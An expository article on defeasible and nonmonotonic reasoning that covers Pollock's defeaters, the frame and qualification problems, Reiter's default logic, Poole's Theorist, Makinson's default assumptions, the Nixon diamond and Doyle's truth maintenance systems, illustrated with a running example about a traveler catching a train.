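# Firm beliefs and retractable assumptions in reasoning

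## Why a reasoner needs assumptions it can withdraw

Defeasible reasoning reaches conclusions that are reasonable now but that the reasoner may withdraw after learning or working out more. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, finds it in medical diagnosis, the interpretation of experiments and everyday practical life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* begins its history with Aristotle, who distinguished the strict proofs of science from everyday arguments about what holds "for the most part". Logicians after Aristotle worked almost entirely on strict proof. In the mid-twentieth century, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that judges apply rules which exceptional circumstances can defeat, and Roderick Chisholm argued that if something looks red, that is a good but defeasible reason to believe it is red. Researchers in artificial intelligence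 rediscovered the idea around 1980, mostly without knowing the philosophers' work, because programs that could only deduce were very bad at planning.

A *firm belief* is something the reasoner treats as settled and uses to limit what else it may assume. An *assumption* is something the reasoner relies on even though its firm beliefs do not establish it. A *conflict* is a set of beliefs and assumptions that cannot all be true. *Retraction* means no longer holding a belief or assumption, which is weaker than believing that it is false. Someone who retracts "the shop is open" may have no view on whether the shop is open.

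### How little follows from firm beliefs

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines a person standing in a courtyard between two clock towers. The person reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other, and reports that the clocks agree. Nobody can look at both clocks at once, so the report depends on the assumption that the first clock did not jump ahead in the meantime.

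Pollock thinks that experience can refine our assumption that things stay put but cannot be its source. To confirm that a property tends to last, an observer has to find the same object again later, and people recognize objects partly by their properties. If a chair and a desk swapped shapes, colors and places while their owner was out, the owner would take each for the other. An observer therefore has to presume some stability before gathering evidence for it. If the argument works, no amount of observation would let a reasoner do without assumptions altogether.

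The presumption weakens with time. Let ρ be the probability that a statement true now is still true one time step later. If the steps are independent, and a false statement is as likely to become true as a true one is to become false, the probability that the statement is true after Δt steps is ½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½. With ρ at 0.99, this is about 0.91 after ten steps and 0.57 after a hundred. It approaches one half as more time passes, so an older observation is weaker evidence about the present, and eventually almost no evidence at all.

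Designers of planning programs met the same gap in the 1960s. Pollock gives the example of an agent in the middle of a dark room with a light switch by the door. The agent knows that walking will take it to the switch and that pressing the switch will turn on the light, but it cannot deduce that the plan will work, because nothing it knows rules out the switch moving while it walks. A programmer can supply the missing premise as a *frame axiom*, a statement that a given action leaves a given property unchanged. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a world with M actions and N properties needs nearly M × N such axioms, so twenty actions and a hundred properties require close to two thousand. Many of these axioms will also be false as stated. For example, an axiom that moving a block leaves its color unchanged can fail if an open can of paint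 is sitting on top of the block.

The *frame problem* is the problem of describing what actions change without also listing everything they leave alone. The usual remedy is a *default*, a rule or statement that a reasoner may assume unless there is evidence against it. In this case, the reasoner assumes that an action leaves a property as it was. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a difficulty with this default, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, points it at a man and pulls the trigger. If the reasoner assumes that the gun stayed loaded, it concludes that the man dies. If it assumes instead that the man stays alive, it concludes that the gun somehow came unloaded. Both assumptions are instances of the same default, which gives no reason to prefer the sensible one. Logicians have since found workable solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of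 Philosophy counts the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers still dispute how a reasoner with many beliefs could tell which ones it needs to check after an action, a broader version of the problem that Jerry Fodor compared to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to succeed. In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy gives the example of a rowboat, which can carry people across a river unless the oars are missing, or broken, or do not fit the rowlocks. One can always add more exceptions. He then imagines giving someone the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. The solver suggests walking to a bridge and, when told there is no bridge, suggests a helicopter. After hearing the answer, the solver objects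 that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Nothing in the puzzle's wording rules these out, but people who do puzzles assume that nothing is present except what the text and common sense require. McCarthy wanted a formal rule for making the same assumption. Outside puzzles, he writes, "it is a rule of conjecture", so a reasoner should hold its conclusions less firmly there.

Even a complete list of exceptions would not help much. Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, considers the rule that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on through all the flightless kinds. Suppose a reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird. To apply the rule, it must first prove that Tweety is not a penguin. It has no information about this, so it cannot conclude that Tweety flies, even though the rule is true. The reasoner needs permission to treat Tweety as a normal bird until something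 suggests otherwise.

In Reiter's airline schedule example, a traveler who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in the schedule concludes that there is none. Nothing in the schedule states this. Listing every route the airline does not fly would be absurd, since those vastly outnumber the routes it does. The traveler's inference is good only if the schedule is complete, an assumption most people never notice making.

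### What a new premise can do to an old conclusion

Logicians call deduction *monotonic*. If a conclusion q follows from a set of premises A, it also follows from any set B that contains all of A. In symbols, if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q. As McCarthy explains, each step in a proof is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps. Adding premises removes none of these steps, so the proof still holds.

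Defeasible reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a conclusion may no longer follow once information is added. If the river puzzle also said that the boat leaks and that there is a bridge a mile upstream, the standard solution would no longer follow, even though the addition contradicts nothing in the original text.

People who reason deductively can change their minds, but to reject the conclusion of a valid deduction they must also reject a premise. Pollock contrasts this with an observer who has seen many white swans, concludes that all swans are white, and then sees a black one in Australia. The observer gives up the generalization but keeps every premise, since each of the earlier swans really was white. A deductive reasoner that accepts information contradicting its beliefs without giving any of them up is in serious trouble, because in classical logic every statement follows from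 a contradiction.

### Mara and the 9:00 train

Mara plans to catch the 9:00 train. She firmly believes that if the timetable is current (C) and there is no disruption (N), then the 9:00 runs (R), or in symbols (C ∧ N) → R. She has not established C or N, but she assumes both, concludes R and sets off for the station.

R follows from C and N by ordinary deduction, but it is defeasible because C and N are both assumptions. N replaces McCarthy's endless list of conditions, since it covers signal failures, fallen trees and everything else that could stop a train, including things Mara has never thought of. C is an assumption of stability, like the one about the clocks. The timetable was right when Mara picked it up, and she assumes it still is.

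Suppose Mara hears, before making any plan, that the drivers are on strike today. A strike is a disruption, so her firm beliefs rule out N. She may not assume it, and so she has nothing to retract. Without N she cannot conclude either that the train runs or that it does not, because her conditional covers only circumstances in which the train is sure to run, and railways do run some trains during strikes.

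On another morning, there is no news of a strike. Mara assumes C and N, waits on the platform, and sees that the 9:00 did not run. Her conditional and the falsity of R imply that C and N are not both true, so she must give up at least one, but logic does not settle which. If she keeps N, she must conclude that the timetable is out of date, and if she keeps C, she must conclude that there was a disruption. She can also give up both and believe only that at least one of them is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of conflict, and Mara faces both. When a defeasible conclusion conflicts with a hard fact, the reasoner must withdraw the conclusion, so Mara drops R. When defeasible conclusions conflict with one another, the reasoner needs some further principle for choosing between them, such as the reliability of the sources, and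 Mara may not have one.

On a third morning, while Mara is still at home, a neighbor remarks that her copy of the timetable may be out of date. C, N and R could all still be true even if the neighbor is right, but Mara has lost her reason for relying on C. Pollock calls information that can force a reasoner to withdraw a defeasible conclusion a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. The neighbor's remark is undercutting, so Mara should retract C, and R along with it, without concluding that the timetable is wrong or that the train is canceled. She can go on assuming N, which the remark does not affect. If she then phones the station and a clerk tells her that the 9:00 is running, she may believe R again, for a different reason.

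### Retraction without news

What Mara saw on the platform and what she heard from her neighbor were both new information. She might also have had to retract R without learning anything new. Suppose she read last week that the drivers would strike on the first Monday of the month, and she knows that today is Monday the 4th. She has both facts when she leaves the house but doesn't put them together until she is halfway to the station.

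Pollock calls reasoning *synchronically* defeasible when added information can overturn its conclusions, and *diachronically* defeasible when further reasoning from the same information can. Other logicians call these external and internal dynamics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of the research has gone into the external kind. But a logic that only pairs sets of premises with sets of conclusions cannot represent Mara's mistake, because R was never a proper conclusion from her premises. Pollock accounts for it by calling a belief *justified* if it survives all the reasoning the person has done so far, and *warranted* if it would survive all the reasoning that the person's information allows. When Mara left the house, her belief in R was justified but not warranted.

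Pollock argues, partly on mathematical grounds, that a reasoner can't think everything through before believing anything. Suppose a reasoner uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and must be certain that a default conclusion P is safe before accepting it. It must at least check that logic alone does not prove P false. Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can list all the unprovable statements, so for some good conclusions the check will never finish. A reasoner that insists on the check will never reach those conclusions, while one that does without it will sometimes believe things it later has to take back. A much weaker language avoids this problem, and Pollock complains that most automated systems use one, but it leaves a great deal that the reasoner cannot express. Pollock's own program, OSCAR, acts on whatever its reasoning supports at the moment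 and corrects itself afterwards. People do the same, usually because they have to act before they could finish checking, for example to catch a train.

### Where the accounts differ

Theorists of defeasible reasoning broadly agree that Mara must be able to withdraw assumptions, but they disagree on three questions about how she should do it.

Theories of reasoning differ on which beliefs a reasoner can retract. On the platform, Mara trusted her conditional and her eyesight and looked for the mistake in C and N. She could instead have suspected that she was on the wrong platform, or that the railway sometimes cancels a train without anything people would call a disruption. In default logic, Reiter's formal theory of defaults, the facts stay fixed and only the assumptions can be withdrawn. Other theories let a reasoner give up nearly any belief, given a strong enough reason.

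**Must a reasoner remember its reasons?** The neighbor's remark was about the timetable, not the train, so Mara knows to withdraw R ("the 9:00 runs") only because she remembers, or can work out again, that R depended on C. If she had stored R without its reason, she might have kept believing it after losing the support for it. But recording every reason takes up memory, and people forget where most of their beliefs came from.

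So far Mara's beliefs have been divided into firm beliefs and assumptions, but firmness could also be a matter of degree. She may well trust her eyes more than her conditional, and the timetable more than her luck with the signals. Some theorists therefore order beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner would give them up, and others replace the two categories with probabilities. An ordering would help Mara on the platform, where she could give up whichever of C and N she held less firmly. If all assumptions count as equal, she needs another way to choose, or she is left with two acceptable explanations of why the train did not run.

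## Fixed facts with default assumptions

One way to decide which beliefs Mara may give up is to sort them in advance into facts and defaults. She never gives up facts, and she uses defaults as far as the facts allow, so she can retract only defaults. In the train example, the conditional (C ∧ N) → R and what Mara sees on the platform are facts, while C ("the timetable is current") and N ("there is no disruption") are defaults.

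### Reiter's default logic

Reiter's default theory, which he published in 1980, consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. The facts are sentences of first-order logic. A default has the form A : B / C. The *prerequisite* A is something the reasoner must already have concluded, the *consistency condition* B is something that must not conflict with its beliefs, and C is the conclusion it may then draw. "Birds fly" becomes

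Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

With this default, we conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing rules out that x flies. A default is *normal* if, as here, its conclusion is the same statement that must not be ruled out.

The difficulty is in "nothing rules out". As Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, explain, the condition has to be consistent with everything the reasoner can reasonably accept, and that includes the conclusions of other defaults, some of which it may not have applied yet. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of beliefs, E, and then check the guess by building a set up from the facts:

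E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Eᵢ) ∪ {C : D contains A : B / C, A follows from Eᵢ, and ¬B does not follow from E}

Here Cn(Eᵢ) is the set of all logical consequences of Eᵢ. Each step adds those consequences, together with the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose condition is consistent with the guess E. If the steps taken together produce exactly E, then E is an *extension* of the theory. Such a set is called a fixed point because the procedure returns the set that was guessed.

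Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. An extension always consists of the facts, the conclusions of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these, so there are two guesses to check. The first leaves out Flies(Tweety), but nothing in it rules out that Tweety flies, so the default applies and the procedure returns a larger set that includes Flies(Tweety). The second guess already includes Flies(Tweety), and the procedure returns it unchanged. The theory therefore has one extension, in which Tweety flies.

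If we add to W the facts that Tweety is a penguin, all penguins are birds, and no penguin flies, the guess that includes Flies(Tweety) becomes inconsistent. Every sentence then follows from it, including the negation of the default's condition, so the default does not apply. The procedure returns only the consequences of W, and the guess fails. The guess without Flies(Tweety) now succeeds, since the facts already imply that Tweety does not fly. The default remains in D and can still apply to other birds.

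Building up from the facts also excludes unsupported beliefs. Suppose a reasoner has no facts and one default, that the shop will be busy unless something rules out a sale. The reasoner could avoid applying the default by believing without reason that there is no sale. That belief would be consistent and break no rule, but the procedure never produces it, so it belongs to no extension.

### Poole's Theorist

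David Poole, a computer scientist, thought that ordinary logic was adequate for reasoning with retractable assumptions, provided that people used it for more than drawing conclusions from what they know. He and his colleagues wrote a program called Theorist, in which the user supplies facts and possible hypotheses, both as ordinary statements. *Explanation and Prediction* (Poole, 1989) defines a *scenario* as any set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the facts. An explanation of a statement is a scenario that, together with the facts, implies it. An extension consists of everything that follows from the facts and a maximal scenario, one to which no other hypothesis can be added without causing an inconsistency. A reasoner with finitely many hypotheses can find a maximal scenario by adding hypotheses until no more fit.

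A hypothesis h in Theorist behaves exactly like the normal default : h / h, which has no prerequisite. Theorist is therefore a fragment of Reiter's system, and Poole argued that the rest was unnecessary. He distinguished defaults, which mean "typically" and can be used to predict, from *conjectures*, which mean "possibly" and can be used only to explain what the reasoner has already observed. On the platform, Mara may conjecture a strike to explain the missing train, but she could not have used that conjecture at home to predict a strike.

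Theorist can reach some conclusions that Reiter's default logic cannot, because its hypotheses are statements, while Reiter's defaults are rules. Suppose Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and members of both groups are normally pacifists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, default logic does not support the conclusion that Smith is a pacifist. Each default applies only once its own prerequisite is established, and the reasoner has established neither. In Theorist, the hypotheses are "if Smith is Amish, Smith is a pacifist" and "if Smith is a Quaker, Smith is a pacifist", so the conclusion follows by ordinary logic.

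But Theorist can also use conditional statements in reverse. Given "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and the fact that Tweety does not fly, it can conclude that Tweety is not a bird. To prevent such inferences, Poole added *constraints*, which can rule out a scenario but cannot help derive a conclusion. For example, a constraint might forbid applying the hypothesis about birds to anything that does not fly. However, whoever writes the constraints must know beforehand which conclusions are unwanted.

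Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, defend a position closer to Poole's than to Reiter's. They argue that someone who accepts the default "from A, infer B" has a defeasible reason to believe "if A, then B", even without believing A. Reiter's logic does not allow this, because a default has no effect on belief unless its prerequisite is believed.

### Makinson's two kinds of consequence

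The logician David Makinson wrote the textbook *Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005) to show that nonmonotonic logic is less strange than it looks. He begins with a reasoner who has a fixed set K of background assumptions and receives a set A of premises. The reasoner can use K in two ways.

With *pivotal assumptions*, the reasoner always adds all of K to the premises, so a statement x follows from A if K ∪ A ⊢ x. Mara can draw more conclusions this way than from A alone, but her reasoning is still monotonic, because a new premise never removes anything from K. Pivotal assumptions therefore work as firm beliefs. If Mara treats C and N as pivotal assumptions and then sees that the train did not run, she has a contradiction, and every statement follows.

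With *default assumptions*, the reasoner uses only as much of K as is consistent with the premises A. A statement x follows from A if K′ ∪ A ⊢ x for every subset K′ of K that is maximally consistent with A. "Maximally consistent" means K′ is consistent with A and no larger subset of K containing K′ is.

At home, Mara's only premise is (C ∧ N) → R. Both of her assumptions are consistent with it, so the only maximal subset is {C, N}, and R follows. On the platform, she adds the premise ¬R. She can now keep either C or N but not both, so the maximal subsets are {C} and {N}. With {C} she concludes that there was a disruption, and with {N} that the timetable is out of date. In both cases exactly one of C and N holds, and that is all she may conclude about them.

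This conclusion goes slightly beyond what she saw. The timetable could have been out of date on the same day as a disruption, but the method rules this out because giving up one assumption was enough to restore consistency. That is sensible if failures are rare and unconnected, but less so if they share a cause, such as engineering works that delay trains and also lead the railway to issue a new timetable.

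The method also handles Mara's third morning badly. The neighbor's remark that her timetable *may* be out of date is consistent with C, so C stays in the maximal subset and she keeps relying on it. The encyclopedia's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists undercutting defeaters among the things default logic fails to represent. In simple cases, Mara can work around this in Reiter's notation by writing a default that lets her assume C only if it is consistent to suppose that nobody has cast doubt on her copy. But she has to anticipate that kind of doubt when she writes the default.

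Adding logical consequences to K can change what Mara is able to conclude. Suppose she also assumes that the station café is open (S), so that K is {C, N, S}. After she sees that the train did not run, the maximal subsets are {C, S} and {N, S}. Both contain S, so she can still conclude, as she should, that the café is open. Suppose instead that K also contains every logical consequence of C, N and S. One of these is (C ∧ N) ∨ ¬S, or "either C and N are both true or the café is closed", which follows from C and N. Taken alone, it is consistent with what she saw, so at least one maximal subset contains it. Her premises rule out C ∧ N, so together with that subset they imply that the café is closed. Mara can no longer conclude that it is open, even though what she saw had nothing to do with the café.

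The same argument works with any statement x in place of S, provided that the premises do not already imply x. Some maximal subset contains (C ∧ N) ∨ ¬x and so excludes x, which means Mara can no longer conclude x. She loses even the conclusion that at least one of C and N is true. If K is closed under logical consequence and conflicts with the premises, the assumptions add nothing to what the premises already imply. The method therefore needs a *belief base*, a list of the statements Mara assumes in their own right.

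Keeping as many assumptions as are consistent with the facts also prevents a contradiction that can arise in reasoning about airline schedules. Under Reiter's closed-world assumption, a traveler denies any simple fact that the database does not imply. Suppose the traveler knows that there is a direct flight either in the morning or in the evening, but not which. The database implies neither flight, so the traveler denies both and contradicts what he knows. If each denial is a separate default, he can keep either denial but not both, which gives two extensions with one flight in each.

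*Circumscription*, McCarthy's method from the river puzzle, also keeps the facts fixed, but it compares possible situations, whereas Reiter and Poole collect statements. The reasoner writes "birds fly" as "birds that are not abnormal fly" and considers only situations in which as few things as possible are abnormal. If A(P) is everything the reasoner knows about the property P, the formula A(P) ∧ ¬∃Q[A(Q) ∧ Q < P] expresses that P fits what the reasoner knows and that no property Q applying to fewer things would also fit. Circumscription allows reasoning by cases and can represent an undercutting defeater as a rule that anything of a certain kind is abnormal, but someone has to choose which properties to minimize. The formula also belongs to second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure, because it ranges over properties as well as objects.

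Straßer divides the current field into formal argumentation, consistent accumulation and semantic methods. Reiter's and Poole's systems are forms of consistent accumulation, and circumscription is a semantic method. Straßer translates logics of each type into the others, so they differ less than their notation suggests.

### The Nixon diamond

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. By default Quakers are pacifists, and by default Republicans are not. These facts and defaults together have two extensions, or consistent sets of conclusions. Nixon is a pacifist in one but not in the other, and the facts don't favor either. Logicians call this example the *Nixon diamond*, after the shape of its diagram.

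A *credulous* reasoner accepts what at least one extension supports, and a *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what all of them support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the choice between them to the reasoner's goal. Someone deciding what to do may want to see every defensible position before choosing one on other grounds, while someone updating their beliefs wants conclusions that no other argument contests. Credulous conclusions can contradict each other, so a reasoner who combined them all would believe that Nixon both was and was not a pacifist.

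Poole works through an enlarged version. Dick is a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally doves and normally religious, Republicans are normally hawks, nobody is both a hawk and a dove, and hawks and doves alike are normally politically motivated. What a reasoner concludes about Dick depends on how it treats the conflict:

| What the reasoner accepts | Religious | Hawk or dove | Politically motivated | Hawk |
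|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what follows from the facts | no | no | no | no |
| What follows without any contested default | yes | no | no | no |
| What every extension supports | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What some extension supports | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Poole prefers the third policy because of another example, in which Polly is big, has feathers and runs. Polly is an emu by one default and an ostrich by another, but a bird in either case. A reasoner who drops every contested default learns nothing about what Polly is, not even that Polly is a bird. Believing whatever some extension supports is too permissive. Whenever there are two extensions, one supports some statement that the other denies, so Poole thinks this policy is closer to saying what "may be true" than to making a prediction.

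The conclusion that Dick is politically motivated is a *floating conclusion*, which every extension supports but for different reasons. At least one of those reasons must be bad, since Dick cannot be both a hawk and a dove. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher John Horty accepts floating conclusions when having an answer is worth the risk of some errors, and advises against them as errors become more serious. That seems right for Mara. If both explanations of the missing train imply that the next one is at 10:00, she can reasonably go for coffee, but she might want better grounds before telling someone to cancel an operation.

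Poole also considers a reasoner that refuses to choose. If a default is a convention meaning "assume this unless told otherwise", then whoever wrote the two rules about Dick forgot an exception, and the right response is to correct the rules. Similarly, a program written in Catala, a language for turning tax and benefits law into software, stops with an error if two exceptions with equal priority apply to the same case.

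### Specificity and layers

So far all defaults have had equal priority, which can give the wrong answer when they conflict. Suppose "penguins do not fly" is only a default. The theory then has two extensions, as in the Nixon diamond, and a skeptical reasoner has no opinion on whether Tweety flies. Most people would say that Tweety does not, because "Tweety is a penguin" is more informative than "Tweety is a bird". According to the *specificity principle*, a default about a narrower class overrides a conflicting default about a wider one.

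Reiter's logic does not include this principle, but the user can add it, for example by changing the consistency condition of the bird default to "x flies and is not a penguin". This avoids the problem with an explicit list of exceptions, where the reasoner had to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, but the user still has to write out the exceptions.

It is also unclear how far the principle extends. All penguins are birds, but university students are only normally adults. If adults normally have jobs and students normally do not, logicians who accept *weak specificity* apply the principle and prefer the default about students. Those who accept *strong specificity* apply it only when every member of the narrower class belongs to the wider one, so it does not settle this case.

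Gerhard Brewka proposed a more general method in 1989. The user sorts statements into layers, T₁, T₂ and so on, with the most reliable in T₁. The reasoner takes as much of T₁ as is consistent, then adds as much of T₂ as is consistent with that, and continues down the layers. Brewka called the result a *preferred subtheory*. There can be more than one, because two statements on the same layer may conflict.

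In the Tweety example, T₁ contains "Tweety is a penguin" and "all penguins are birds", T₂ contains "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety does not fly", and T₃ contains "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety has wings". The reasoner accepts all of T₁ and T₂. It cannot add the first statement in T₃ without contradiction, but it can add the second, so it concludes that Tweety has wings and does not fly. Some other logics do not conclude that Tweety has wings, because an exceptional bird may be exceptional in every way. Logicians call this loss of conclusions the *drowning problem*. Whether a reasoner should keep a property may depend on its cause. Robert Koons suggests that penguins should not inherit the strong forelimb muscles of typical birds, since those muscles are causally connected with flight.

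Layers would settle Mara's problem on the platform. If she ranks the timetable above her luck with the signals, she adds C first, can no longer add N consistently, and concludes that there was a disruption. She needs some basis for the ranking, but it need not be specificity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the reliability of sources and the legal principles that a higher law prevails over a lower one and a later law over an earlier one. Layers are also strict, so a reasoner will give up any number of assumptions in T₃ to keep a single one in T₂.

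Even when all the rules are ranked, it can be hard to decide which to apply first. In one of Horty's examples, a captain orders the heat on in winter, a major orders the window kept shut in winter, and a colonel orders the window open whenever the heat is on. In winter, a soldier who always follows the highest-ranking order that currently applies begins with the major's, because the colonel's does not apply until the heat is on. He shuts the window and then turns on the heat, and by then it is too late to obey the colonel. Brewka and Thomas Eiter argue against this step-by-step method for rules of this form, and their approach would leave the heat on and the window open. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub think the rules are incoherent. Horty replies that they make sense as orders and prefers the open window.

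### Who decides what is a fact?

Reiter and Poole both leave it to the user to supply the facts, and mistakes in them can have serious consequences. If the facts in W contradict one another, the only extension contains every sentence in the language. A fact can also be false but consistent with the others. Suppose Mara was standing on the wrong platform and the 9:00 left from another. She has recorded ¬R as a fact, so she rejects C or N. If the station then confirms that the timetable is current and that there was no disruption, and she adds those as facts too, W becomes inconsistent. The logic gives her no way to retract ¬R, which she recorded because of what she saw.

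Defenders can reply that Mara should not have treated it as a fact, since anything doubtful can be a default assumption instead. Suppose she keeps only one fact, that the 9:00 did not appear to run, and treats four statements as assumptions: C, N, the conditional (C ∧ N) → R, and "if the train did not appear to run, it did not run". Given that fact, the four assumptions cannot all be true, but any three of them can. There are therefore four maximal consistent subsets, each leaving out one assumption, and Mara can again consider the possibility that she was on the wrong platform.

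The reply works, but it weakens Mara's skeptical conclusions. The train ran in the subset that leaves out the assumption about appearances, but not in the other three, so Mara cannot conclude that the train failed to come, even though she has been staring at an empty track. She can recover that conclusion by putting the assumption about appearances on a higher layer. If she puts the conditional there as well, she is back to choosing between C and N. In a layered theory, then, a fact is a statement on the top layer, and a user who wants it to be open to doubt can move it down. The method does not include an account of when to move it. Theories of *entrenchment*, which order beliefs by how reluctantly a reasoner gives them up, are attempts to provide one.

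### The cost of checking consistency

Checking the consistency condition of a default in first-order logic may never finish, as Pollock's argument from Church's theorem implies. Brewka and colleagues point out that a program searching for a proof of a valid first-order formula will eventually find one, but no algorithm can do the same for every statement that follows from a default theory.

If the language has no "all" or "some", a program can always find the answer, but it may take a very long time. Deciding whether a default theory has an extension, or whether some extension contains a given statement, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Deciding whether every extension contains the statement is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Both classes are on the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a scale of difficulty whose first level includes NP. The two levels correspond to two nested searches. The program has to find the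 right set of defaults, and testing each set means solving problems of ordinary logic that are already hard. Even if it could solve those problems instantly, it would still have to search among the defaults. Twenty separate copies of the Nixon diamond have 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million.

These results concern the worst case, which users can avoid in several ways. They can restrict both the formulas and the ways defaults interact, though restricting the formulas alone is not enough. With normal defaults, a program can sometimes answer a question by looking only at the relevant part of the theory, which does not seem possible in general. Other programs translate default reasoning into *truth maintenance*, the task of recording which conclusions rest on which assumptions. Logic programming offers another restricted form of default reasoning. In a rule such as "flies if bird and not penguin",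 a program treats "not penguin" as true when it cannot derive "penguin". Researchers used a language of this kind to build a planning aid for Space Shuttle controllers. Default logic can require more computation than classical logic, but it can also state some bodies of knowledge exponentially more briefly.

### Missing extensions and lost conclusions

Some default theories have no extension. For example, a café might fill up whenever people expect it to be quiet, and a reasoner's only default might be to conclude that the café is not quiet if it is consistent to suppose that it is. If the reasoner's beliefs leave open that the café is quiet, the default applies and rules that out. If its beliefs already rule that out, the default does not apply, and the reasoner has no grounds for ruling it out. Default logic therefore gives this reasoner no acceptable set of beliefs, even about matters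 unrelated to the café.

Normal defaults cannot defeat themselves in this way, because each one concludes exactly what it assumed to be possible. A theory with only normal defaults always has an extension. The reasoner can find one by listing the defaults in some order and repeatedly applying the first that fits, and every extension comes from some such order. Adding more normal defaults may enlarge an extension but never destroys it. Poole would use only normal defaults, but Brewka and colleagues think users need others to describe how rules interact, such as the bird default with its exception for penguins. Witold Łukaszewicz found a way to allow these and still guarantee an extension. In his version, the reasoner remembers the consistency condition of each default it has applied and refuses any later default that would violate one. The café default violates its own condition, so the reasoner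 never applies it and keeps its other beliefs.

A subtler problem affects even normal defaults. Suppose a reasoner has no facts and two defaults. The first default is that the bakery is open. The second is that if the bakery or the market is open, the bakery is closed. Only the first can apply initially, so the reasoner concludes that the bakery is open, and therefore that the bakery or the market is open. This satisfies the second default's prerequisite, but that default does not apply because its conclusion contradicts what the reasoner already believes. The only extension is therefore one in which the bakery is open.

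Now suppose the reasoner adds "the bakery or the market is open" as a fact. It already believed this, because it follows from the belief that the bakery is open. With this fact in place, the reasoner can apply the second default before the first and conclude that the bakery is closed, which gives a second extension. A skeptical reasoner can then no longer conclude that the bakery is open, even though adding a fact it already believed should not change its conclusions.

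The note left out where the statement came from. In *cumulative default logic*, a variant that Brewka published in 1991, the reasoner stores each conclusion together with the consistency conditions it depends on. The entry for "the bakery or the market is open" includes the condition that the bakery is open, so the reasoner cannot use that entry with the second default to conclude that the bakery is closed.

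## Keeping a record of what each conclusion rests on

Programmers had been keeping records like those in Brewka's cumulative default logic since the 1970s, so that when one assumption out of hundreds turned out to be wrong, a program could withdraw the conclusions that depended on it and keep everything else. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner has to remember its reasons, but the designers of these programs thought retraction could not work well without such records.

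Jon Doyle wrote an influential program of this kind, which he called a *truth maintenance system*, for his master's thesis at MIT and published an account of it in 1979. He soon changed "truth" to "reason", a more accurate name because the program keeps track of reasons and cannot determine what is true. It works alongside another program, the problem solver, which contains the knowledge of the subject and draws the inferences. If the problem solver infers that Rex is a mammal from "Rex is a dog" and "all dogs are mammals", Doyle's system records only that one statement follows from two others. It treats all three as symbols with no internal structure. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester 1990) says that the idea of a separate module for beliefs mattered more than any particular mechanism inside it.

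### Beliefs that are in or out

Doyle's system represents each statement by a *node* and labels the node *in* if the reasoner currently believes the statement and *out* if not. A statement whose node is out may still be true. "The 9:00 runs" and "the 9:00 does not run" have separate nodes, and on the morning of the strike both are out.

A *justification* is a recorded reason that links a conclusion to the beliefs and assumptions it rests on. In Doyle's system it has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out, and a node is in when it has at least one valid justification. Suppose Mara has phoned the station, and a clerk has told her that the 9:00 will run. Let K be the assumption that a clerk who says this is reliable. Her records then include these justifications:

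| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| C: the timetable is current | empty | "the timetable is out of date"; "someone has cast doubt on this copy" |
| N: there is no disruption | empty | "there is a disruption" |
| K: the clerk is reliable | empty | "the clerk is unreliable" |
| R: the 9:00 runs | C; N | empty |
| R: the 9:00 runs | K; "the clerk said it will run" | empty |

An assumption is a node that the reasoner believes because another node is out. In the simplest case, the other node is the assumption's denial. Mara believes N because she does not believe that there is a disruption. The out-list for C also contains a doubt about her copy, so the neighbor's remark can make C go out while "the timetable is out of date" stays out.

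The out-list serves the same purpose as the consistency condition in Reiter's logic, but it is much easier to check because Doyle's system only looks up whether a node is out. In *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1994) complains that the logical theories made this quick check difficult or impossible, even though people had wanted assumptions partly to save time.

However, the labels reflect only the justifications the problem solver has recorded so far. On the Monday when Mara failed to connect the date with the strike, both facts were in, but no justification linked them to "there is a disruption", so N was in too. Once she connected them, the problem solver recorded a new justification, "there is a disruption" came in, and N went out. Doyle's system can therefore represent a retraction that results from thinking rather than from new information.

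### Relabeling after a change

Suppose the neighbor now says that Mara's timetable may be out of date. The problem solver adds a justification for "someone has cast doubt on this copy", and the system updates the other nodes. The lecture slides *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describe the steps. The system lists every node that the change could affect, here C and R, and temporarily clears their labels. It then looks for a valid justification for each. C has none, so it goes out. R can no longer rest on C and N, but K and the clerk's statement still support it, so it is in again. N was not on the list, so the system leaves it alone. If Mara had not phoned the station, R would have gone out as well.

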